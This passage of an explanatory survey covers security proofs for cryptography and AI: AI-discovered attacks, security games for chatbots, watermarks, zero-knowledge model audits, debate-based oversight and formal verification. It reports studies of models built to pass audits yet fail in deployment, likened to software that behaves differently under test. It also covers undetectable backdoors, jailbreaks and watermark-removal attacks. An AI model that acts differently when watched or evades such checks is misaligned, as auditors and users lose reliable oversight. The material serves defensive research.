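Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that the criticism rests on philosophical errors and a misunderstanding of what theoretical cryptographers do. Ivan Damgård was more conciliatory in *A "Proof-Reading" of Some Issues in Cryptography* (2007), arguing that theorists and practitioners both often misunderstand what security proofs mean in practice. The two sides disagree less about the facts than about how to describe them. A loose or faulty proof is a reason to distrust that proof, and under concrete security, the approach Bellare and Rogaway promoted, authors are already expected to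 state how much their reductions lose. Koblitz and Menezes are right that readers have to calculate the effect of that loss before they rely on a theorem.

A badly built scheme can be broken even if its hardness assumption is sound. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to search published cryptographic constructions for flaws. Eight constructions failed at their stated parameters or did not meet their stated claims. In an electronic voting protocol, for example, a coerced voter could no longer hide how they had voted. None of the attacks solved the underlying hard problem, and every failure was "one level above the assumption it rests on". The targets were not a random sample, so the result can't be used to estimate a failure rate for published schemes.

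### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Cryptographers believe that certain problems are hard mainly because capable people have tried and failed to solve them. In 2026, AI systems began working on these problems too, and some of these beliefs changed. That July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, but affects no production system.

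October brought a more fundamental result about 3-SAT. This problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), from 1999, held that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is

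$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, so no fixed $c$ can work. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found its own refutation on 16 October with no human input.

Both companies produced proofs that a computer can check. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the Cryptography Engineering blog, had warned in July that such proofs are still highly sensitive to the theorem's wording. Szeider checked OpenAI's theorem statement in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it correctly states the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

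After the refutation, theorems that assume ETH no longer support their conclusions. One such theorem shows that, if ETH is true, no method is substantially better than the obvious one for finding $k$ mutually connected points in a network. The theorem is still correct, but its premise is false. Its conclusion may still be true, but would now need a different argument.

The refutation does not make 3-SAT easier in practice. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version will ever beat the standard method for solving such problems.

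Most deployed cryptography does not depend on ETH either. Its proofs assume that a problem such as factoring large numbers is hard, and the usual definition of "hard" requires only that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem. The running time of the new algorithm still grows faster than any polynomial. RSA has also stayed in use for decades despite factoring methods that take less than exponential time, because its users choose longer keys to compensate.

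The refutation has affected cryptography indirectly, because researchers have reused its techniques. kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, reports that a group in Bochum released a subexponential algorithm for the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography. For well-chosen curves, the best attacks on ordinary computers had been exponential. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote under Nigel Smart's prompting, applies the same ideas to some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It says the inputs would have to be astronomically large before the method gave an advantage. These results change how security grows with key length, but they provide no practical attack on the keys in use.

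### The joint statement of 5 December

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company had discovered, during tests of unreleased models, that some of the cryptography used to secure the internet is weaker than people had believed. The flaws are mathematical and were there from the start, so they are not bugs in one company's software. The companies name no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the public faces no immediate threat, but they plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

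The statement undermines confidence in some widely used cryptography without identifying which. If the weakness is in a problem that a proof assumes to be hard, the reduction is still valid, but it guarantees less than people thought. Outsiders can't calculate how much less until they know which problem it is and how much work the attack takes.

The companies report that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. They also say the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's earlier papers on lattices. Those papers do concern the mathematics behind several of the new standards.

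*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the cryptographers' group CIRG, explains that Anthropic found a much faster quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. The improvement appears as each structured component grows. The NIST standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep that size at 256 and add components to increase security. Against their smallest versions, the attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, many more than older attacks take. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advises organisations that already use these standards to do nothing for now.

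Nobody can break the standards at their present sizes, but there is now less reason to trust structured lattices in the long run. Anthropic looked for faster attacks on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices and found none, which CIRG considers meaningful evidence that those systems are secure.

Hardness assumptions limit only attackers with bounded computation. In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) nonetheless use them to offer provable safety against an adversary with "unbounded intelligence". Computational hardness can also help attackers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

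### A security game for AI systems

In the security game that Villa and colleagues adapt to AI systems, the attacker wins if the system's answer is not "helpful and harmless" (the condition $\phi$). A second condition rules out trivial wins, such as training a model to answer that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

AI systems make mistakes even when nobody attacks them, so the game needs a baseline. A system is *$p$-complete* if its answers satisfy $\phi$ with probability at least $p$ for any efficient way of choosing prompts without access to the model. The attacker's advantage is then

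$$\Pr[\text{attacker wins}] - (1-p).$$

If a system is 97% complete and an attacker can make it fail 10% of the time, the advantage is 0.07.

The game provides a common framework for comparing designs that their inventors describe in different terms, which makes their assumptions easier to notice. Villa and colleagues examine several systems that restrict what an AI agent may do. Progent checks each use of an outside tool against a set of rules but does not address harmful text output. Conseca has a language model write a policy for each task and then enforces it mechanically, but a compromised planner could still split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. Conseca also depends on the model that writes the policy being safe.

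Villa and colleagues also construct a system in which a "creative" AI proposes an answer and a "boring" AI accepts or rejects it. They prove that if each part is complete and secure for its own condition, the whole is complete and secure for both conditions together. Engineers can then study the parts separately, as cryptographers do when they build a protocol from simpler schemes. But when the boring AI rejects an answer, the user gets an empty reply, and whether that counts as helpful again depends on $\phi$.

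The theorem assumes that the parts are secure, and no reduction shows that they are. Breaking ElGamal would solve a problem that mathematicians have studied for decades, but getting a chatbot to give a harmful answer solves no known hard problem.

The AI game also cannot be run as defined. The challenger in the encryption game only has to compare the guess with the coin flip to see who won, but in the AI game it has to evaluate $\phi$, which Villa and colleagues describe as "not implementable". A tester could use human judges or a classifier instead, but would then be measuring violations of the judges' or classifier's standard rather than of $\phi$. Auditors can refute a false epsilon by experiment because a successful membership guess is easy to recognise, but they cannot refute a claimed advantage this way without first settling what counts as harm.

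If the baseline $p$ is zero, no attacker can have a positive advantage, so a system that always fails is perfectly secure under this definition. Because $p$ has to hold for any efficient way of choosing prompts, a single prompt known to defeat the system brings $p$ down to the system's success rate on that prompt. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) may therefore lower $p$ instead of adding to the attacker's advantage. Anyone who reports a small advantage should also report $p$.

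Private training can learn a pattern that many examples share, as it did for the mathematics model described earlier. Villa and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they also argue that hiding every training example conflicts with learning from it, and that a classifier hiding them all could not tell cats from dogs. The conflict is real, though, for a fact that only one example teaches.

### What undetectable watermarks guarantee

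A watermark for generated text is a hidden statistical signal that lets a company recognise what its model wrote. A security game works much better for watermarks, because winning it means telling two models apart.

In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir consider an adversary who can send any number of prompts to a model and must guess whether it adds a watermark. They construct a watermark for which no efficient adversary without the secret key can do more than negligibly better than random guessing. Their only hardness assumption is that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), which almost all of cryptography also requires. They also prove that someone with the key can detect the watermark in any reply with enough randomness, and will almost never flag text written independently of the key.

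To see how it works, treat the text as a string of bits. The model gives the next bit some probability $q$ of being 1. An ordinary model draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if $u$ is at most $q$. The watermarked model instead computes $u$ from the secret key, in a way that looks random to everyone else. The detector recomputes each $u$ and gives the bit a score:

$$\ln(1/u) \text{ if the bit is 1}, \qquad \ln(1/(1-u)) \text{ if it is 0}.$$

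Unrelated text scores an average of 1 per bit. In watermarked text, ones tend to coincide with small values of $u$ and zeros with large ones, which raises the average to $1 + \ln 2$, or about 1.69, if both values of each bit are equally likely. Over 1,000 such bits, watermarked text scores about 1,693, while other text scores about 1,000 with a standard deviation of 32. When the model is certain of the next bit, $u$ has no effect on its choice, so a model reciting the alphabet can't add a watermark.

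If $u$ depended only on the key and the position of the bit, a repeated prompt would always get the same reply, and users would notice. The model therefore begins each reply with an ordinary random opening, long enough that the same one almost never occurs twice, and computes the later values of $u$ from that opening and the key.

Undetectability strongly supports the claim that the watermark does not make the model worse. Any efficient test that could show a drop in quality would also distinguish the watermarked model from the original, which the theorem rules out.

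The proof of undetectability shows that people without the key cannot notice the watermark. It does not show that the key's owner can still find the watermark after someone edits the text, a property called *robustness*. In this scheme, changing a word in the random opening changes every value of $u$ computed from it, and the detector loses the signal. Christ, Gunn and Zamir also prove that a user who can specify how a reply begins can avoid any undetectable watermark by requesting the text one token at a time.

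In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024), Christ and Gunn built a more robust undetectable watermark. It survives a constant fraction of random substitutions and deletions but needs stronger hardness assumptions. Omar Alrabiah and colleagues later showed in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2025) that the underlying codes also tolerate a limited number of errors chosen by someone who has seen earlier encoded messages. This is closer to a real attack, since an attacker can collect many watermarked replies before editing one.

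Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark can withstand every attacker who tries to remove it without spoiling the text. The two main premises are that the attacker can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt, and can make small changes that often preserve quality and that, over many steps, can lead to almost any other good answer. The final text then has little connection with the original, so a detector that still flagged it would also have to flag a lot of text that never had a watermark.

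Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can meet both premises using a model weaker than the watermarked one, and that this will get easier as AI improves. The premises are plausible for an essay, which a writer can rephrase in many ways, but they are probably harder to meet for a long mathematical proof, where most small changes introduce a mistake.

The impossibility theorem is compatible with the robust watermarks because their guarantees assume a limit on how much of the text an attacker changes, and the theorem does not. A company with a robust watermark could safely claim to recognise long, varied passages that people have copied or lightly edited, but not everything its model wrote after a determined person has reworked it.

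## What does a proof exchanged between a prover and an auditor show about a model?

Suppose an insurance company uses a secret AI model to approve or deny claims, and an auditor wants evidence that the model is accurate. The company won't hand over the model because competitors might copy it, but it can use cryptography to prove that the model reached a certain score on the auditor's dataset while revealing nothing else about the model. The proof is very strong evidence of the model's accuracy on that dataset. Whether it is also evidence of accuracy on next year's claims depends on how the auditor chose the data and how much there was.

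### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

To fix which model the proof is about, the company first publishes a *commitment*, a short string computed from the model's parameters and a random number. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes two properties a commitment needs. It must be *hiding*, meaning the string reveals nothing about the model, and *binding*, meaning the company can't later produce a different model that matches the same string. In most practical schemes, at least one of these properties rests on a hardness assumption.

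The company then gives a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing more. A common illustration has a prover with two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind verifier. The verifier hides the balls, randomly swaps them or leaves them in place, and shows them again. The prover then says whether the verifier swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover is always right (*completeness*). If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row (*soundness*). The verifier already knew whether it had swapped the balls, so the answers reveal only that the colours differ (*zero knowledge*).

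Proofs about neural networks also use random checks. Most of a network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. To check whether $A$ times $B$ is $C$, a verifier can pick a random vector $r$ and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $C$ is wrong anywhere, the two results almost certainly differ. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications, while recomputing the product the standard way takes 69 billion. Current systems use a related method called sumcheck, which also works when the verifier has only commitments to the matrices.

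These systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so their proofs rest on the added premise that equations that hold modulo the prime also hold for ordinary integers. This can fail. For example, 10 = 3 is true modulo 7 but false for ordinary integers. In *Sable*, a proof system for language models, Solberg (2026) points out that a dishonest prover could use this to change the computation and still pass. Sable therefore also enforces size limits on the numbers at each step.

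### The proved statement

Let $h$ be the company's model, $c$ its published commitment, and $S$ a dataset of $n$ past claims $x_i$ with their correct decisions $y_i$. The company proves that it knows a model $h$ and a random number $\rho$ such that

$$\text{Commit}(h;\rho) = c \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) = y_i] \ge t.$$

The sum counts the model's correct decisions, so the statement is that the committed model scores at least $t$ on this dataset. The safety claim is that the model is accurate in use:

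$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) = y] \ge t,$$

where $D$ is the distribution of claims that customers actually file. The proof doesn't connect the two. A model that had memorised the answers for $S$ and denied every other claim would satisfy the proved statement with a perfect score. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which cars ran software that behaved differently under test, and warn that AI models could do the same.

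The certificate also covers only the committed model. To show that it hasn't switched models since the audit, the company has to attach a further proof to each decision that the committed model produced it.

### Models that pass the audit and fail in use

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (July 2026) that a company can exploit the gap between the audit dataset and real use without breaking any cryptography. They worked mainly with decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of simple tests. One model could be certified at over 99% accuracy on the audit data and still score below 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. Other models treated men and women almost equally in the audit and almost as unequally as possible afterwards. Preliminary experiments suggest that neural networks have the same weakness.

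Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly exposed to the problem. Three have no protection against it, and the other three are exposed if the audit uses public data, which their designers suggest or allow. The remaining three schemes withstand the problem, but even they certify only the data in the audit or the queries customers have already sent.

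One of the exposed schemes certifies differentially private training. It proves that the company ran the training algorithm correctly, but the company supplies the training data, and the proof does not show how many records concern the same person. The scheme does not use the audit data, so choosing them differently would not help. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, but leave the details to future work.

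They stress that the earlier proofs are technically correct. The proofs fell short because they were about a dataset, and the auditor wanted to know about the distribution.

### A definition about the distribution

Luck and colleagues propose a new security definition. Apart from a small, stated error, a company should pass the audit only if its model has the desired property on the distribution $D$. They meet this definition by changing the order of events:

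1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws $n$ independent cases from $D$ and sends them to the company.
3. The company proves in zero knowledge that the committed model's error rate on those cases is at most $t + \delta$, where $t$ is now the error rate the auditor wants and $\delta$ is a margin for chance.

The company has already fixed the model, so neither the model nor its training data can depend on the auditor's choice. The score is therefore an ordinary statistical estimate of the model's performance on $D$. Luck and colleagues prove that a model with a true error rate of at most $t$ fails with probability at most $2e^{-2n\delta^2}$. A model with a true error rate above $t + 2\delta$ passes with at most about the same probability.

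With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, this probability is below 0.1%. If the auditor wants an error rate of 5%, a pass supports the claim that the true rate is at most 9%. With 40,000 cases and a margin of 1 point, that limit falls to 7%.

The auditor needs fresh data for every audit, because the company learns the cases during the proof. The auditor also needs to count attempts, because if a bad model has a 5% chance of passing, a company that submits 20 bad models has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

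The theorem assumes that the auditor can sample from the distribution that matters. If the auditor draws cases from a public benchmark, the theorem still holds, but $D$ is then the benchmark, and a model can do well there and badly on real claims. The guarantee also covers only average accuracy, so a model that wrongly denies every claim from a group that files 4% of them can still be 96% accurate.

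### How many samples an audit needs

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a measured rate $\hat{p}$ is likely to be from the true rate $p$ when the $n$ samples are independent:

$$\Pr[|\hat{p} - p| \ge \delta] \le 2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

To estimate a rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the auditor sets $\delta$ to 0.05 and the right-hand side to 0.05, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 738.$$

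The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the model or on how many customers the company has. It does depend heavily on the margin of error. An estimate to within 1 point takes 25 times as many samples, or about 18,400.

If a system fails one time in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $0.9999^n$. This drops to 5% at about 30,000 trials, so an auditor who sees no failures in 30,000 trials can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or more with 95% confidence. If one trial fails, the auditor needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

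A cryptographic proof removes doubt about whether the company ran the committed model and added up the score correctly, but it does not reduce either number, because the remaining doubt comes from having seen only a sample. Solberg calculates that a false statement passes Sable's check with probability about $2^{-103}$, under standard assumptions about hash functions, so in an audit with 95% confidence, nearly all the remaining risk of error comes from sampling.

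For a language model, someone also has to decide whether each of the 30,000 answers was a failure. A proof can show how a particular classifier rated them, but it doesn't solve the problem of defining harm.

### What can be proved about a language model in late 2026

Bicakci called such proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026). By November, two systems could produce them: FlashProve and Solberg's Sable. FlashProve, introduced in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that the model produced a given response. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same order of events as Luck and colleagues to language models, with the auditor choosing the test text after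 the company commits.

| System | Largest model tested | Proving time | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 401 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them used for each token | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens on one GPU, in batches of 24 | By default, the model's top choice for the next token; hides the parameters |
| Sable | 32.8 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents | The whole reply, including any random choices; does not hide the parameters |
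| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, counting only the main operations | The model's score on text that the auditor chose; designed to hide the parameters |

Generating a proof still takes much longer than running the model. Solberg reports that it takes 41 to 50 times as long with Sable, and Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts FlashProve at 71 to 93 times. That is probably too slow for every message in a popular chatbot, but it is practical for an audit. An approve-or-deny decision needs only one token, so at FlashProve's speed the insurer could use one GPU to prove its decisions on 738 claims of 1,024 tokens each in about two hours, or on 30,000 claims in about three days.

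Sable would not suit this insurer. Solberg estimates that a system of its kind would leak a secret model's parameters after about 20,000 proofs, and an audit with 30,000 separate proofs would exceed that number. Solberg recommends it for models whose parameters are already public.

Song's more basic objection is that these systems prove statements about a converted version of the model, not the original. Language models normally run on floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and the order of operations, so the proof systems first convert the model to whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, the version that Sable proves agrees with the original's top choice for the next token only 86.3% of the time. Solberg answers that the provider must serve the whole-number version to customers. This need not reduce quality much, since the converted versions of two newer models scored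 within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. But if the provider proves the accuracy of one version and serves the other, the certificate doesn't apply to what customers get.

Song's alternative checks random pieces of the ordinary floating-point computation and allows for rounding. The guarantee is weaker because, at the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would make the proof require about 6.6 times the resources.

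Proving how a company trained its model is much harder than proving what the model does. Liang and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image network. At that rate, proving the 100,000 steps that Google used for VaultGemma would take nearly three years, even if each step took no longer for a language model. Liang and colleagues avoid this by proving only how well the finished model performs.

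### Hardware attestation

An auditor can rely on a chip instead of a mathematical proof, through a process called *remote attestation*. Many modern processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's operator is not supposed to read or alter. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program, then uses a secret key to sign the fingerprint together with a fresh random number from the auditor. The auditor checks that the signature traces back to the chip's maker, that the fingerprint matches the approved software, and that the random number is the one they sent.

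Attestation takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof, and it can cover the ordinary floating-point model, so no stand-in is needed. But it relies on different premises, which Song lists as the maker's secret keys, the chip's built-in software and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use. If any of these fails, the auditor could accept a false report.

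The audited company may also own the machine. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's documentation excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the guarantee for its H100 chip. Such attacks are practical. In October 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from servers with current Intel processors, in an attack called TEE.fail. Anyone with such a key can forge attestation reports. Attestation is therefore more convincing when an independent data centre holds the machine than when the audited company keeps it in its own building.

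Bicakci proposes attestation for a public agency that scores grant applications with AI. Attestation can show that the approved model and scoring rules processed the original application, but it "does not certify that the model made a good decision." It doesn't change the sample sizes or the need for fresh data.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that takes less computation and needs neither special chips nor long proofs. During setup, the provider commits to its model. For each answer, it also commits to all the intermediate values, and the verifier follows one random path through them. The check adds only milliseconds and can catch a provider that swaps in a substantially different model. Nobody has yet shown that it withstands a provider that invents the intermediate values.

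### Debate as an interactive proof

Allen and colleagues also describe checking by dispute. Two parties run the same long computation and commit to every intermediate state. If their results differ, a referee asks both for the state at the halfway point. If those states match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed part until one step remains, then checks only that step. For a computation of a million billion steps, this takes about 50 rounds.

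*Debate* applies this idea to questions that depend on human judgement. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers before a judge weaker than either of them, and training rewards the system the judge favours. The hope is that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved a version of this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Suppose the insurer's question is whether any of 10,000 medical records contradicts a claim. A person could judge any one record but has no time to read them all. One debater lists a verdict for every record, the other points to a verdict it says is wrong, and the judge reads only that record. The theorem covers any task that breaks down into steps like these. An honest debater can win with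 not much more work than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with far more computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is.

The theorem assumes that the judge gets each step right. A second theorem allows judgements that vary between occasions, but it requires the final answer to be insensitive to small changes in them. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most $\eta$, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most $K\eta$, and the judge needs more human judgements when $K$ is larger. Both theorems also assume that the honest debater can carry out every step of the task.

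This last assumption can fail. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number $N$ is prime, splits the possible divisors into a million ranges, and claims that no range contains a divisor. If $N$ is really the product of two large primes, exactly one of the claims about the ranges is false. The opponent can quickly establish that $N$ isn't prime, but it would have to factor $N$ to find the false claim, which may be infeasible. Beth Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020.

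*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks one and marks its estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, the estimator can assign a probability of 0.999999 to each range being free of divisors. The estimator no longer has to find the false claim, and a prover that can't factor $N$ either can't tell which estimate is badly wrong.

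The theorem shows that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. The argument about $N$ isn't stable, since lowering every estimate from 1 to 0.999999 puts the conclusion in doubt. It would be just as unstable if $N$ were prime, so an honest prover would need a different argument. We don't know how many important questions have stable arguments.

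### Experiments with debating models

Experiments have tested a looser form of debate, in which models argue in ordinary language. Akbir Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Weaker models acting as judges answered correctly 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any debate. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judge could rely on those quotations without trusting either debater.

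Results are less encouraging when the judge has the same information as the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks. Debate consistently beat using a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, it helped when only the debaters could read the source text, but had mixed results otherwise. Safety claims would often concern the harder case, where the judge can see the evidence but isn't capable enough to evaluate it.

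These results do not refute the theorems, because neither experiment followed the theorems' protocols or checked their premises. A judge who is wrong 24% of the time after a debate is far less reliable than one who gets every step right. Some evidence suggests that training the debaters helps. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael (2024) trained models to win debates against copies of themselves, which made judges more accurate. Accuracy did not improve when they trained a single model to persuade the judge with no opponent.

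## What is guaranteed when a neural network or a program is formally verified?

Formal verification proves that a program or neural network has an exactly stated property for every input in some range. The proof is about a mathematical description of the system, and the property may be much narrower than people expect from the word "verified".

### Specifications, models and proof checkers

Python has a function that works out how many numbers are in a range. If the range starts at 0, stops before 10 and goes up in threes, the answer is 4 (for 0, 3, 6 and 9). CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, computes this for a positive step as

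$$1 + \left\lfloor \frac{\text{stop} - 1 - \text{start}}{\text{step}} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With three 64-bit numbers as inputs there are more than $10^{57}$ combinations, so a tester can try only a tiny fraction of them. A proof can cover them all, because it reasons about the formula for arbitrary values. Testing has its own advantage, which is that it runs the real program.

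In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used both. They had AI agents rewrite this function and thousands of others in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Such a proof needs a specification (the property to be proved) and a *formal model* (a mathematical description of the system, here the Lean copy of the code). The *proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

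A proof about the copy shows nothing about Python if the copy is wrong, so the agents first tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. These tests could still miss a copying mistake that matters only for very unusual inputs. By 9 November 2026 the agents had finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, and the work had led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of the reported bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

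Other projects prove properties of the compiled program, the instructions that the processor runs, without using a copy of the source code. They still need a formal model of the processor, but the same model can be used for many programs.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a machine-checked proof to provide its stated guarantee. It includes the specification, the formal model and the proof checker. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that verifying compiled programs makes the trusted base much smaller, partly because the compiler no longer has to be free of bugs. The seL4 developers took the same step. Their 2009 proof showed only that the kernel's C code matched its specification, and they later extended the proof to the compiled binary.

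The proof is outside the trusted base, because the checker rejects a faulty one. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are therefore excellent candidates for writing proofs. He writes that "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean to prove security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's reference software. The trusted specifications and processor model make up about 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the total. A human reviewer can skip the rest, but the trusted part would still fill about 500 pages.

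### Local robustness of a neural network

Nobody can write down a formula for which grids of pixels show a cat, so nobody can prove that a network recognises cats. (Proposals to prove whole AI systems safe run into the same lack of a specification.) Researchers usually prove something more modest, that small changes to an input don't alter the answer. A network $f$ is *locally robust* at an input $x$, with radius $r$, if

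$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ within distance } r \text{ of } x.$$

The definition of robustness doesn't require the network's answer to be correct. A network that mistakes a cat for a dog can be robust at that picture, and a network that labels every image "dog" is robust everywhere. Papers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof of robustness succeeds at a given radius. A certificate for one photograph doesn't establish that the network is robust at another.

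One way to prove local robustness is to follow ranges of values through the network. Suppose two pixels have brightness $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. A neuron that computes $2a - b$ then outputs a value between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for every neuron, layer by layer, gives a range for each final score. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the answer.

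These ranges are often too wide because the method doesn't account for inputs that neurons share. If a later neuron computes $a - a$, the true result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Better tools tighten the ranges and split hard problems into cases, which can take exponentially long. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such tools, began in 2020, and α,β-CROWN won every edition from 2021 to 2025. It can handle networks with millions of parameters, but large language models have billions.

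Another approach is to design the network so that its outputs can't change faster than its inputs. If the top score in such a network leads the runner-up by 1, moving the input by less than $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, can't change the answer, and checking this takes almost no extra computation. In *LipNeXt* (2026), Kai Hu and colleagues scaled image classifiers of this kind to between one and two billion parameters. Size is therefore less of an obstacle than it used to be, at least for networks designed to be easy to certify.

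Most of these tools don't produce a proof that a small, separate checker could verify, so the guarantee depends on the entire tool being correct. In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024), Xingjian Zhou and colleagues built test networks with hidden counterexamples and found leading tools certifying false properties. Many proofs also treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard (2020) used this difference to find inputs that fool networks within their certified radius.

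### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* works for a network of any size, because it needs only the network's answers. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in a picture and asks the network to classify the result. It does this many times and gives the most common answer. If the top answer has probability $p$, which must be above a half, then no change smaller than

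$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the outcome of the vote. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For a probability of 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is about 1.16.

The formula comes from working out the worst case. Suppose the network answers "cat" for 99% of the noisy copies, and an attacker moves the picture a distance $r$. The easiest network to fool would answer "cat" only on one side of a straight boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move. For 99% of the copies to fall on the "cat" side, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from the original picture, a distance of 1.16. After the move, the probability of "cat" is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, where $p$ is the original probability and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, here 0.5. A move of 0.5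 lowers the probability from 99% to about 91%, and it takes a move of 1.16 to lower it to 50%.

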